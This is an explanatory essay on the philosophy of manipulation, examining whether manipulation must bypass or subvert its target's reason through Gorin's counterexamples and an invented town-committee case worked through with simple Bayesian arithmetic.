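# Manipulation that makes its target reason better, and whether it refutes the view that manipulation bypasses reason

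## What does it mean to say that manipulation bypasses reason?

Manipulation, in the sense that concerns philosophers, is a way of influencing what other people believe, want, feel or do. The word comes from the Latin for "hand" and still has a literal use, as when an orthopaedist manipulates a fracture. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first record of the psychological sense in English to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on it to the 1970s. Philosophers wrote little about it until the 2000s, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein began to promote nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that predictably shift behaviour without removing options or adding large costs. People in medicine and public policy began to debate whether nudges are manipulative, and philosophers had no agreed account of manipulation with which to answer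 them.

Flattery, guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are everyday examples of manipulation. Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" to mean reprogramming a person's whole mind, by brainwashing or by direct interference with the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this "global" manipulation and distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation, which is the subject here.

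### Between persuasion and coercion

Most accounts start by comparing manipulation with related forms of influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She may argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commissions. This is rational persuasion, because she gives the staff reasons they can examine and reject. She may offer overtime pay, which changes their options but leaves them free to decline. Or she may threaten to fire anyone who goes home early, which is coercion because it leaves them no acceptable alternative. Coercion does not confuse its targets, however. An employee who gives in to the threat understands the situation, and the threat would fail if she did not.

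The manager could also find out which salesman most dreads letting his colleagues down, and sigh about loyalty where he can hear her. She would not be arguing with him or threatening him. Most people would call this manipulation, but it is hard to say what makes it manipulation.

Much manipulation involves deception, though nagging, for example, does not. To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. As Sunstein points out in *Manipulation*, one can do this without lying. A seller can advertise an airline ticket at "just $199" and leave out a hundred dollars of fees.

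In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) find it unhelpful to define manipulation only as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, partly because philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion very well either.

What manipulation is and when it is wrong are separate questions, though people often confuse them because the word usually carries blame. If manipulation is any influence that is neither coercion nor argument, and it is always wrong, whatever the stakes, then argument is the only legitimate influence short of coercion. Few would accept that conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an example from the same entry, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Hardly anyone thinks that he acts wrongly on balance. Manipulation may still be pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is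 always a moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. On that view, the interrogator ought to prefer an honest method if he has one. Other philosophers treat manipulation as only prima facie wrong. They presume that it is wrong, but think that in some cases the presumption fails and there is no moral reason against it to outweigh. Both camps agree that the interrogator manipulated the terrorist, and their dispute presupposes this.

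### The bypass-or-subvert view

The most popular way to define manipulation appeals to reason. Lawrence Stern wrote in 1974 of "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result, and Cohen, who quotes the phrase, finds versions of it throughout the later literature. Marcia Baron, in 2003, focused on the manipulator's attitude, arguing that manipulators either do not see other people as rational or do, but feel "an impatience over the nuisance" of treating them accordingly. Claudia Mills, writing about politics in 1995, described manipulators as people who pass off bad reasons as good ones and care about reasons only as "causal levers".

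The bypass-or-subvert view holds that manipulation necessarily either bypasses or subverts its target's rational capacities. Gorin (2014) formulates this view in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* but rejects it. Rational capacities are the abilities to revise one's beliefs by logic and evidence, to weigh options against one's own values, and to act on the resulting judgment. To bypass these capacities is to influence someone without engaging the capacities at all. To subvert them is to engage them but keep them from working properly.

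The usual examples of bypassing are extreme. Gorin borrows one from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a man named Black has equipment that acts directly on another man's brain and so determines what he will choose. A more ordinary case would be whispering messages to someone who is falling asleep. Gorin takes an example of subversion from Eric Cave. You and a friend are on the way to a play that he never wanted to see, and he stirs up your partly suppressed compulsion to check the stove. You turn back, and you both miss the play. You haven't changed your mind about the merits of going, but the compulsion has interfered with your ability to act on your decision. Officials who frighten the public before pushing through a security law interfere instead with people's ability to give each consideration its proper weight.

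Two other definitions belong to the same family, and "bypass account" is a convenient name for any definition built on the idea.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences a person's decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They write that the mark of manipulation is that people who discover it afterwards "feel played".

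For Susser and colleagues, in *Online Manipulation*, the issue is whether the target is aware of the influence, and they state that a person can be manipulated and still decide rationally. In their example, a lover of martinis plans an evening of drinking that she herself thinks unwise. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and does not drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, although her decision is the better one by her own standards. Here they disagree with the bypass-or-subvert view, since it is hard to find anything wrong with her reasoning.

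Overt tactics pose a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. People often know when they are being guilt-tripped. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, so strictly speaking there was only an attempt at manipulation. This explanation fits a clumsy guilt trip better than it fits a teenager who openly nags for a new phone and gets it.

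Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering far too much, such as a friend's cheerful description of an option or a vivid public campaign against texting at the wheel. It also makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, a deer warning on a remote road is clearly not manipulative, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage is borderline. Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open. He says it refers to people who have been tricked or fooled, or whose capacity to deliberate has not been adequately engaged, and he wants an objective standard, so that the target's own impression does not decide the matter. This makes the definition flexible, but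 distinguishing manipulation from other influence then depends largely on a judgment about how much deliberation is enough.

### The framing effect

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation, or that 10 percent die. Both statements report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for cases where rewording the same facts changes what people choose.

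Gorin, who traces the medical evidence for the framing effect to a 1993 paper by Donald Redelmeier, Paul Rozin and Daniel Kahneman, imagines a doctor who exploits it. His patient is ninety, is unlikely to live another six months, and believes that no treatment is ever futile. She insists on a treatment that he has already decided not to give her. To spare her feelings, he tells her truthfully that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, and she turns it down. If he had said that 90 percent survive, she would have kept demanding it.

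The patient listens, understands the figure and draws a conclusion from it, so the doctor has not bypassed her reason. But her conclusion depends on a choice of words that has no bearing on her chances, and it goes against what she cares about most. A defender of the bypass-or-subvert view can therefore say that the doctor subverted her rational capacities. On the hidden-influence definition, the case counts as manipulation because she does not notice that the framing influences her. Sunstein judges frames case by case. He finds it manipulative, at least mildly, to tell people that they will triple their risk of death from heart disease when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. But he sees a good argument that deliberation remains sufficiently involved when officials stress what people will lose by wasting energy rather than what they will gain by saving it.

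Some defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to frame the number one way or the other, so choosing the more useful frame cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a packed subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not make it acceptable for a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The example at least shows that a deliberate frame is not innocent merely because some frame was inevitable.

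### Why the view attracts, and where it covers too much

The bypass-or-subvert view is appealing largely because it fits cases like these. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine (it almost certainly does not), a hidden message could send viewers out to buy a drink without any deliberation, and people would readily call that manipulation. The view also fits the compulsion about the stove and the sales tricks that Cohen collects, such as a high asking price that raises a buyer's offer, or an inferior item placed beside the one the seller wants to sell.

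The view also clearly distinguishes manipulating people from giving them reasons, and this distinction seems to explain why manipulation is wrong. As Gorin reconstructs the argument, persuading people with reasons is harmless or even admirable, and it works by engaging their rational capacities. Manipulation is objectionable, so it must work by bypassing or subverting those capacities, and this must be what makes it objectionable. The argument takes for granted that nobody can manipulate people by giving them good reasons, which Gorin challenges with his counterexamples.

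A condition is necessary for something if nothing counts as that thing without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, and being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle. A traditional definition of manipulation lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Philosophers test the definition by looking for real or imagined counterexamples, which are either acts that meet all the conditions but are not manipulation, or acts of manipulation that fail to meet at least one.

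The standard objection to bypass accounts is that influence can bypass reason without being manipulative. People smile at clerks and wear good suits to job interviews, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is like the rest of the year. Both acts influence others without giving them reasons, and normally nobody would call either one manipulative. The same goes for a moral appeal that asks people to imagine how they would feel on the receiving end. Cohen extends the objection to tone of voice, which helps to settle whether a sentence is an order, a plea or a joke. If every such performance bypasses reason, then bypass accounts imply that all use of language is manipulation.

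If defenders define "bypass" so narrowly that it applies only to things like brain devices and subliminal messages, guilt trips and nagging no longer count as manipulation, because their targets go on deliberating. If they define it broadly enough to include every influence that is not rational, the smile and the suit count as manipulation again. Sunstein uses the word "sufficiently" to try to avoid both problems.

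The complaint is serious for anyone who offers bypassing as a complete definition of manipulation. It does not affect the bypass-or-subvert view as Gorin states it, because that view claims only that all manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, and other things may do so too. Refuting it requires an act that really is manipulation and that leaves the target's rational capacities working properly. A defender can dispute that a proposed case meets either condition.

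Some philosophers suspect that manipulation has no necessary conditions and that its instances share only a family resemblance. Jongepier and Klenk observe that, if this is right, almost any interesting condition will eventually be found to have a counterexample. A successful counterexample would then show less than it seems to, because manipulation might still typically bypass or subvert reason.

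Suppose a persuader plays on someone's bias or stirs up an emotion, and the person responds by rethinking the evidence more carefully. The persuader's methods look manipulative, but they leave the person's rational capacities working better. Either this is not manipulation, or the persuader bypassed or subverted something along the way, or manipulation need not threaten reason.

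## How does Gorin argue that manipulators need not threaten rationality?

Gorin tests the bypass-or-subvert view under four interpretations, each more generous to its defenders than the last. For each interpretation, he finds manipulation that it covers and manipulation that it misses. He concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments, which he calls rather surprising.

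### Bypassing and interfering

The strictest interpretation of the view is that all manipulation bypasses reason, as a brain device would. Gorin takes another example from Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her. They instil the motives he wants her to have and remove the values that held her back.

Gorin's counterexample is a case he calls Election. Jones is running for president and has no chance without religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches, though he is privately very sceptical about God and the Bible. If the quotations win him votes, Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated the voters. But the strategy relies on the voters' own reasoning, since it works only if they infer from what he says that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

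Gorin expects a defender of the bypassing view to abandon it at this point and say that Jones subverted the voters' rational capacities, because he intended them to vote in a way they probably would not have if they had known more. The rest of the paper is about what "subvert" could mean.

It could mean active interference, where the manipulator directly produces a state of mind that stops the target's rational capacities from working properly. Examples are the revived compulsion to check the stove and the fear that officials stir up before they push through a security law. Gorin's counterexample is the doctor who quotes a death rate so that his ninety-year-old patient will turn down a treatment he never meant to provide. Gorin thinks the doctor exploits a flaw already in her reasoning, rather than putting her into a state that prevents her from deliberating. The contrast is not entirely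 sharp, because the compulsion about the stove also existed before anyone exploited it, and a death rate may work partly by frightening people. But this matters little to Gorin's argument, since his next interpretation covers such flaws whoever caused them.

### The depressed patient

Gorin calls this interpretation Narrow Purpose Subversion. It holds that a manipulator subverts someone's rational capacities when he changes her behaviour through a process that keeps those capacities from fulfilling their function, which is to help her achieve her own ends, given the beliefs, values and preferences she actually has. By this standard, the doctor did subvert the ninety-year-old's reason, because his framing led her away from her own ends.

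Framing can also move people towards their ends. Gorin imagines a patient whose severe depression makes it hard for her to choose the option that fits her considered judgments, the ones she would stand by on reflection. Her doctor frames the information so that she chooses it anyway. Gorin gives no medical details, but suppose the patient has always favoured operations with good odds, and while she is depressed any mention of a risk makes her refuse. The doctor tells her only that 90 percent of patients survive.

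The depression was keeping her rational capacities from fulfilling their function, and the framing leads her to the decision she would have reached if they had been working properly. Gorin describes the framing as "a kind of proxy for the rational capacities". He concludes that some manipulation does not weaken the ability of the rational capacities to do their job and may "actually enhance this ability or even supplant it".

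Many people will object that this doctor is not manipulating anyone. Gorin anticipates this in a note and suggests that they infer it from two beliefs, that manipulation is wrong and that the doctor does nothing wrong. He shares the feeling that the doctor does not act wrongly, all things considered, but he rejects the inference because he thinks manipulation is not always wrong, or even always pro tanto wrong. He briefly states two conditions that he thinks excuse it here.

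This explains why someone might resist Gorin's verdict but gives little reason to accept it. The best reason to accept it is that the doctor uses the same technique as the one who steered the ninety-year-old. If the technique made that case manipulation, it should make this one manipulation too, whatever the doctor's aim.

Robert Noggle, who regards manipulation as a kind of trickery, thinks that the aim does matter. According to Cohen, Noggle holds that a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what she has reason to do is practising therapy, not manipulation. Cohen replies that it can be both. His example is Freud's method of transference, in which the therapist covertly takes on the role of the patient's parent and draws the patient's love towards himself, to help uncover what the patient is trying to hide. Cohen finds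 this obviously manipulative, even if the patient ends up acting on better reasons. He is convincing about Freud's therapist, who hides a good deal from the patient. A doctor who chooses between two true sentences does something much milder, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it manipulation.

### From Lucrative Suicide to Global Warming

Gorin offers another counterexample to the narrow interpretation, which he calls Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God, and after long reflection he has concluded that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James collects the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself.

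Jacques reasons soundly from his beliefs and values to his action. James has not clouded his cousin's judgment or exploited a cognitive bias, so the narrow interpretation cannot explain the manipulation.

A defender may answer that Jacques's suicide was still unreasonable. Perhaps a life without God can have meaning, or perhaps nobody should die over a metaphysical argument. James gave Jacques a reason that explains his suicide but arguably does not justify it. Gorin therefore offers a wider interpretation, Wide Purpose Interference, on which the function of the rational capacities is to guide people towards behaviour that good reasons support, whether or not those reasons figure in their current beliefs and desires. James interfered with that function by exploiting a mistaken belief, so the case no longer counts against the view.

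Cohen cites Lucrative Suicide as sufficient proof that manipulation need not subvert reason. Gorin is more cautious. He allows that the wide interpretation accounts for the case, and he looks for other counterexamples to that interpretation.

Gorin starts from Claudia Mills's view that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. James does not quite do this, because Jacques already took God's non-existence to be a reason for suicide. Gorin therefore amends her account to include manipulators who exploit a mistake the target is already making. He then argues that the account is in tension with Mills's claim that manipulators care only about whether a reason works, since such manipulators will offer good reasons whenever those are the most effective. Gorin thinks Noggle's account has the same problem and also overlooks paternalistic manipulators, who steer people towards what the manipulators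 believe is the right choice.

Gorin gives two cases meant to show a manipulator using good reasons. In Trust Me, a speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. You would not believe it today, so he spends the time earning your trust. He gives you sensible advice, convinces you of various things with sound arguments, makes true claims you can easily check, and criticises other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie.

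In Gorin's example Global Warming, a candidate called Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows that she will lose if she campaigns mainly on this, so she asks polling experts what voters care about and adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these positions and wins. Most of her voters oppose her environmental policies, which she immediately begins to carry out. Gorin also stipulates that the popular policies were the right ones, so her voters had good reasons for their choice.

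In both cases the targets do what they have good reason to do, and do it for those reasons. Gorin judges that the speaker and Green still manipulate them. If he is right, even the most generous version of the bypass-or-subvert view is false.

### Intact, substituted and improved reasoning

Gorin's argument requires only that manipulation can leave someone's reasoning intact, not that it can improve it. Jacques follows the arguments about God, and Green's voters assess the policies she defends, all reasoning no better or worse than before. The target in Trust Me may learn a good deal in two months, but she learns it from sound arguments, as she would from any honest friend.

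The doctor's framing gives the depressed patient a substitute for reasoning. It seems to help her in the way a dialysis machine does the work of the kidneys without making them healthier. She reaches the decision that good reasoning would have given her, but she reaches it because of the wording. If the doctor had misjudged what she wants, the same framing would have led her just as easily to the wrong decision, and she would have been no better able to notice. When Gorin writes that framing may "enhance" the ability of the rational capacities to fulfil their function, he can mean only that their function gets fulfilled, since he defines the function by the result.

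The case allows a more favourable reading. Gorin counts the ability to act on one's own judgment about what one has most reason to do among the rational capacities. If the patient still knows what she thinks best and her depression only stops her from acting on it, a reassuring frame might offset her gloom and restore that ability, which would improve her reasoning in one respect. Gorin says too little about her state of mind to settle which reading is right, though his word "proxy" suggests the less favourable one.

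Cohen has an example that comes closer to improvement, though he uses it against a definition of manipulation that Gorin proposed elsewhere. Michael advises Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree until the market recovers. The advice is excellent, and he is about to follow it himself. But he has noticed that Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans by keeping a straight face and speaking without enthusiasm. Cohen counts this as manipulation, and it leads Rachel to consider the advice on its merits, which she would not otherwise have done. However, Michael improves her reasoning by preventing a bias from being triggered, which is easier to accept than using a bias to make someone think harder.

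The case of the depressed patient is also weaker evidence against the bypass-or-subvert view than it may seem. The view holds that manipulation either bypasses or subverts reason, so a counterexample must be a case of manipulation that does neither. Election shows that manipulation need not bypass reason, but a defender can accept this and still hold that some manipulation does. The depressed patient shows at most that manipulation need not subvert reason in the narrow sense, so the defender can still say that the doctor bypassed her reason.

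One could naturally say this about framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists framing effects among the influences that bypass conscious attention, and links many such influences to mental processes that are fast, automatic and hidden from the person who has them. The patient hears and understands the figure, so her rational capacities are engaged to some extent, which is enough to rule out bypassing on Gorin's strict definition. A defender will reply that the difference between "survive" and "die" changed her decision, and that her reasoning never dealt with that difference. Gorin drops bypassing after Election and does not consider this looser version.

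Trust Me and Global Warming do not have this weakness, because neither involves framing or any other bias. Gorin's case against the view therefore rests mainly on these two.

### Does the advice manipulate, or only the plan?

Suppose that during the two months the speaker in Trust Me tells you, correctly, that your roof needs repairs. He shows you the damp patch, and you are persuaded to have the roof mended. Gorin finds it plausible that the speaker is manipulating you when he gives you the argument, and that your decision is at least partly a product of manipulation. It sounds odd, though, to say that he manipulated you into mending your roof, because he did not care whether you mended it. If he manipulated you into anything, it was into trusting him, which was what he wanted.

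One could go further and say that no single piece of advice is manipulative and that the manipulation lies only in the plan behind it. Similarly, a burglar who rings the doorbell to check whether anyone is home has not yet burgled the house, although ringing the bell is part of how he does it.

Cohen describes a plan of this kind in an example named after the salami technique, getting what one wants slice by slice. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, which would benefit Daphne. Gabby is indifferent between A and D. Daphne recommends B, for reasons that Gabby finds sensible. Once Gabby has settled on B, C starts to look reasonable, and after some time with C, she needs only a few arguments to move to D. Cohen holds that Daphne manipulated Gabby without compromising her reasoning, either at any single step or overall. The example is somewhat less clear than Trust Me, because D attracts Gabby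 partly because she has got used to C, which is not a reason to choose D. Still, the manipulation seems to lie in the overall scheme, which Gabby knew nothing about.

If only the plan is manipulative, Gorin's conclusion should be reworded to say that people can use good arguments to manipulate, although offering the arguments is not itself manipulation. The bypass-or-subvert view could still be false, because a plan is also a way of influencing someone. If the plan manipulates its target without bypassing or subverting her reason, the view is false, so its defenders have to show that the plan does one or the other.

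In Trust Me, defenders of the view that manipulation bypasses reason can point to the lie. The speaker planned to end with a gross deception, which by most standards would have subverted your reason. Gorin removes the lie from the story so that your trust does you no harm, but he also removes the part that most clearly made the plan manipulative. His main evidence is that if you found the speaker's journal a year later, you would reasonably judge that he "was manipulating" you all along. But that phrase can describe something never completed, just as a woman who turned back halfway was crossing the road even though she never crossed it. Your reaction to the journal fits an attempt at manipulation that the speaker had to abandon.

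This reply is incomplete, because the speaker succeeded in part of his plan, which was to make you trust him. Gorin says you had good reason to trust him, since the only thing that counted against it was the coming lie, which was never going to happen. But that shows only that trusting him did you no harm. He intended to deceive you for two months, and if you believed he was dealing with you honestly, you were mistaken the whole time. The wide interpretation does not count this mistake, because it defines the function of the rational capacities by the behaviour they produce. Yet Gorin's own list of rational capacities begins with the ability to assess and revise beliefs.

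A defender can therefore say that the speaker subverted your reason by misleading you about himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Bělohrad's similar claim that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk considers a related reply on behalf of Noggle, who defines manipulation as an attempt to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. Klenk's example is a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. The reply is that her voters may break a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk answers that this comes close to a vicious circle, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make people break a norm against being manipulated. He concludes that the norm the politician breaks is about her own conduct.

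The defender can avoid the threat of circularity by appealing to the simpler norm that beliefs ought to be true, which a false belief about a politician's motives violates. The defender must then show that hiding one's motives deceives people about them. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, denies that it generally does. He separates deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, which leaves them ignorant without making them believe anything false. Following Thomas Carson, he accepts that withholding information can be deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. Cohen also argues that some manipulators hide nothing, such as a mother whose daughter recognizes her guilt trip and gives in anyway. That is a good objection to Bělohrad's general claim, but it does not help Gorin, because both of his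 manipulators have something to hide.

Cohen's distinction does not obviously clear either of them of deception. The speaker in Trust Me keeps quiet about his plan, but he also criticises other people for lying, and so presents himself as someone who objects to lies. This part of his campaign is a performance, not a good reason or a sound argument. Voters normally expect candidates to tell them what they mainly intend to do in office, and Green designs her platform so that emissions will not seem central. Most of her supporters oppose the policies she ran to carry out. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were the right ones, so the purpose of her voters' reasoning was not defeated in the wide sense. It was defeated in the narrow sense, because they failed to get what they wanted as a result of her concealing her priorities. A defender who counts defeating the purpose of someone's reasoning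 in either sense as subversion can therefore explain Global Warming. Gorin refutes the two interpretations separately and does not consider combining them.

Removing the concealment from Gorin's case makes it a purer test, but it also makes the politician seem less manipulative. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* retells the case without the secret priority, so that the politician uses rational arguments only because they are the most likely way to win. It then imagines a political trickster who switches to rational argument on discovering that voters are rational and well informed, and reports "a lingering sense" that he would still be acting manipulatively. That is weak evidence against a popular definition, since many people would simply think he had learned that honesty works.

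An ulterior motive is not enough for manipulation. Cohen points out that if people always act from self-interest, as some thinkers have believed, then nearly all good advice has an ulterior motive, and it would be unhelpful to call all of it manipulation. He compares two versions of a story about David, who hopes to meet Dina's friend at a party. In one, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would make useful contacts there, while also thinking that her friend may come along. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. In the other, David knows that Dina is attracted to him and approaches her with the same good advice. Cohen thinks David now manipulates her, even though her reasons for going to the party have not changed.

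Gorin can tell the two apart with a "transparency norm", which Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* from a companion chapter that Gorin published in the same year. The norm forbids people to hide their intentions from someone when those intentions are relevant to that person's own intentions or interests. David's hopes matter much more to Dina if she is attracted to him. The planned lie matters to the person who is learning to trust the liar, and Green's priorities matter to her voters. But if these people are manipulators because they hide something their targets would want to know, a defender of the view that manipulation bypasses reason will say that they also leave their targets to reason from a false picture.

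The dispute then depends on whether misleading someone subverts her reason. A juror who convicts on the basis of an expert forgery reaches a false conclusion, but she may have weighed the evidence perfectly, with her rational capacities working as they should. If misleading her does not count as subversion, Trust Me refutes the bypass-or-subvert view. Election would already have refuted it, since Jones's voters also reason well from a false belief about him. If misleading her does count, the view survives both cases, but then every successful deception subverts reason, however well the victim thinks. Gorin has the stronger position if subverting someone's rational capacities means keeping them from working properly, because nothing in Trust Me does that.

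## What would manipulation that improves someone's reasoning look like?

A better test of the bypass-or-subvert view needs a persuader who uses a bias, an emotion or a false impression, and a target who reasons better as a result. Gorin's examples do not combine the two. Trust Me and Global Warming rely mainly on good arguments, and the frame that helps his depressed patient takes the place of her own reasoning. The committee case was invented to provide this test.

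### Dana, Omar and the residents' report

Dana sits on a town committee that will soon vote on closing a homeless shelter. She has read only a short summary, and she thinks closure would be harmless because the residents will find beds elsewhere. She has not opened the residents' own report on what closure would mean for them. Her colleague Omar knows that she hates to be outdone. Over coffee he casually mentions, truthfully, that her rival on the committee has read the report. That evening Dana reads it closely and reasons well about it. In the basic version of the case, Omar wants her to decide on good information, however she votes.

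His influence works in two stages. The remark stings, which draws her attention to the report, and she then reasons for herself about what it says. The sting explains why she reads the report, but her conclusion depends on its contents. If the residents had written that nearly all of them had somewhere else to go, the same remark would still have led her to read it, and she would have come away surer that closure was harmless. The depressed patient's decision has no such second stage, because the reassuring frame pushes her towards the operation whatever the facts about it are.

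Omar may have given Dana a reason to read the report, but he was counting on the news about her rival to sting. If a colleague has read the report, perhaps it is worth reading, and Dana will be at a disadvantage in the debate if she hasn't. But suppose she already knew that the chair and two other members had read it, and didn't care. Only the news about her rival moves her.

A more serious worry is that the two stages may not stay separate. Dana's rivalry could affect how she reads, so that she hunts for a mistake her rival missed or settles on whatever conclusion her rival rejects. The example stipulates that this doesn't happen. Cohen describes a case in which a similar motive does harm. A debater presents a valid formal proof, expecting that his listener will be unable to follow it and too embarrassed to admit this, even to himself. The listener ends up confused, and his wish to save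 face stops him from asking the question that would help him, whereas Dana goes to the evidence because she doesn't want to look worse than someone else.

### Six variants

Each variant changes one feature of the basic case that might affect whether Omar manipulates Dana or whether he wrongs her.

(a) Omar influences Dana through a fitting emotion. Instead of mentioning the rival, he remarks that the people who wrote the report will lose their beds if the vote goes through, and Dana feels uneasy about deciding without having heard them. Her unease is fitting because the decision will affect their lives.

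(b) The manipulation works through an irrelevant bias. Dana, like many people, wants things more when they are scarce. Omar truthfully tells her that the office has one copy of the report left, and she takes it home. The number of copies doesn't affect whether the report is worth reading.

(c) Omar lies by telling Dana that her rival has read the report. She now has a false belief about her rival, but none about the shelter.

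(d) Omar speaks up only because the report helps his side. He opposes closure, and he knows the report as a whole weakens the case for it. If it had strengthened the case, he would have kept quiet. He still wants Dana to read all of it and weigh it properly, because that is how it will help him.

(e) Omar wants Dana's vote and does not care how she reasons. He would be just as pleased if she skimmed a page and voted his way to spite her rival. He mentions the rival because it is the first thing he thinks of that might work, and Dana happens to read carefully.

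(f) A year ago, Dana told Omar that she neglects her reading and asked him to needle her about her rival whenever he saw her neglecting it. When he does, she may or may not remember asking him to.

The lever in the basic case, rivalry, falls somewhere between (a) and (b). It has nothing to do with homeless people, but wanting to be at least as well prepared as a colleague is close to wanting to be well prepared, which is a good motive for a committee member.

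Influence can be manipulative even when the emotion it produces is fitting. Cohen notes that you can make people feel guilty about something they really did wrong and still "rub it in" manipulatively. He also describes a beggar who follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity and wants to set an example for his children. He acts on his own values when he gives, but Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated him by choosing the moment so shrewdly. Omar could do the same in (a) by waiting until Dana has just walked past someone sleeping in a doorway.

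Variant (f) resembles a trick that many people play on themselves. Cohen's examples of small manipulations in an ordinary morning include an alarm clock that its owner has set ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency. The owner knows the clock is fast, so the trick works only while she is too sleepy to subtract the ten minutes. Dana's arrangement can work even if she remembers why Omar is mentioning her rival, because the mention might still hurt.

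### What the report does to her confidence

Before she reads the report, Dana is 80 percent confident (odds of 4 to 1) that closing her shelter would be harmless. The report has two parts. The first records that most of the people who had slept at a nearby shelter failed to find another bed after it closed. Suppose such a record is six times as likely to exist if closing Dana's shelter would be harmful as if it would be harmless, which makes it 6 to 1 evidence against her view.

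Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is simplest to apply with odds. Dana starts with odds of 4 to 1 that closure is harmless and multiplies the second number by six. Her new odds are 4 to 6, so her confidence falls to 4 out of 10, or 40 percent.

The second part of the report lists hostel places that have opened since the other shelter closed. This evidence counts 3 to 1 in favour of her view, so she multiplies the first number in her odds by three. The odds become 12 to 6, or 2 to 1, which raises her confidence to about 67 percent. This assumes that each part carries the same weight whether or not she has read the other. The whole report therefore leaves her somewhat less confident than she was at the start.

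Now suppose that Omar wants the shelter to stay open and steers Dana only to the first part, by telling her that her rival was up half the night with the chapter on the other shelter. Dana reads that chapter and settles on 40 percent. She has reasoned flawlessly from what she read, since she has no reason to suspect that Omar selected it. But the whole report supports a figure of about 67 percent. Before Omar spoke, she was 13 points above that figure, and now she is 27 points below it. Although she has read more, she is worse informed about what the residents' evidence shows.

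Whether this changes her vote depends on how sure she needs to be. If she would close the shelter at 60 percent confidence or more, reading the whole report would not change her vote, but reading only the first part would reverse it. If she insists on 75 percent, she votes against closure either way, and Omar's selection distorts her belief without changing her vote.

The order of the two parts makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. If Dana read the second part first, her odds would rise to 12 to 1, about 92 percent, and then fall to the same 2 to 1. But order can affect real people. In an example of Cohen's, you want someone to be furious with a colleague, and you know he will suspect that colleague of a blunder. You describe the blunder first and name the person who was really responsible only a few sentences later. By then the listener is angry with the colleague, and the truth does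 not fully calm him down. If Omar understood this, he could give Dana the whole report and still influence her unfairly by handing it over in two instalments.

Pointing people to part of a text is often harmless. Cohen observes that highlighting passages to help a reader concentrate on the main ideas is not manipulation. Omar also points Dana to a passage, but he picks it because it helps his side. If he always picks the most damaging chapter, her confidence will usually fall, even when the report as a whole ought to raise it. Her conclusion then depends less on what the residents found and more on what Omar wants.

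Variant (d) leads to the same problem more slowly. In the single vote on the shelter, Dana reads the whole report and arrives at 67 percent, as she should. But if Omar does this with every report, over the years he will prod her to read the ones that help him and let her neglect the rest. Her opinions will drift towards his even though she reasons well from a complete document each time.

### Four things that "reasoning better" can mean

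Dana's reasoning can improve in at least four ways: she can put in more effort, draw conclusions that better fit her evidence, have fuller or less one-sided evidence, or reach a conclusion closer to the truth. In the basic case, she puts in more effort, draws careful inferences and has better evidence than the summary gave her. Whether she also ends up closer to the truth depends on how closure would affect the residents.

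A person can work harder at reasoning and still reason worse. If Dana's rivalry affects how she reads the report, she may stay up all night looking for the flaw her rival missed, talk herself into dismissing the first part, and count only the second. She then ends at 92 percent, despite having the whole report and working harder than anyone else on the committee.

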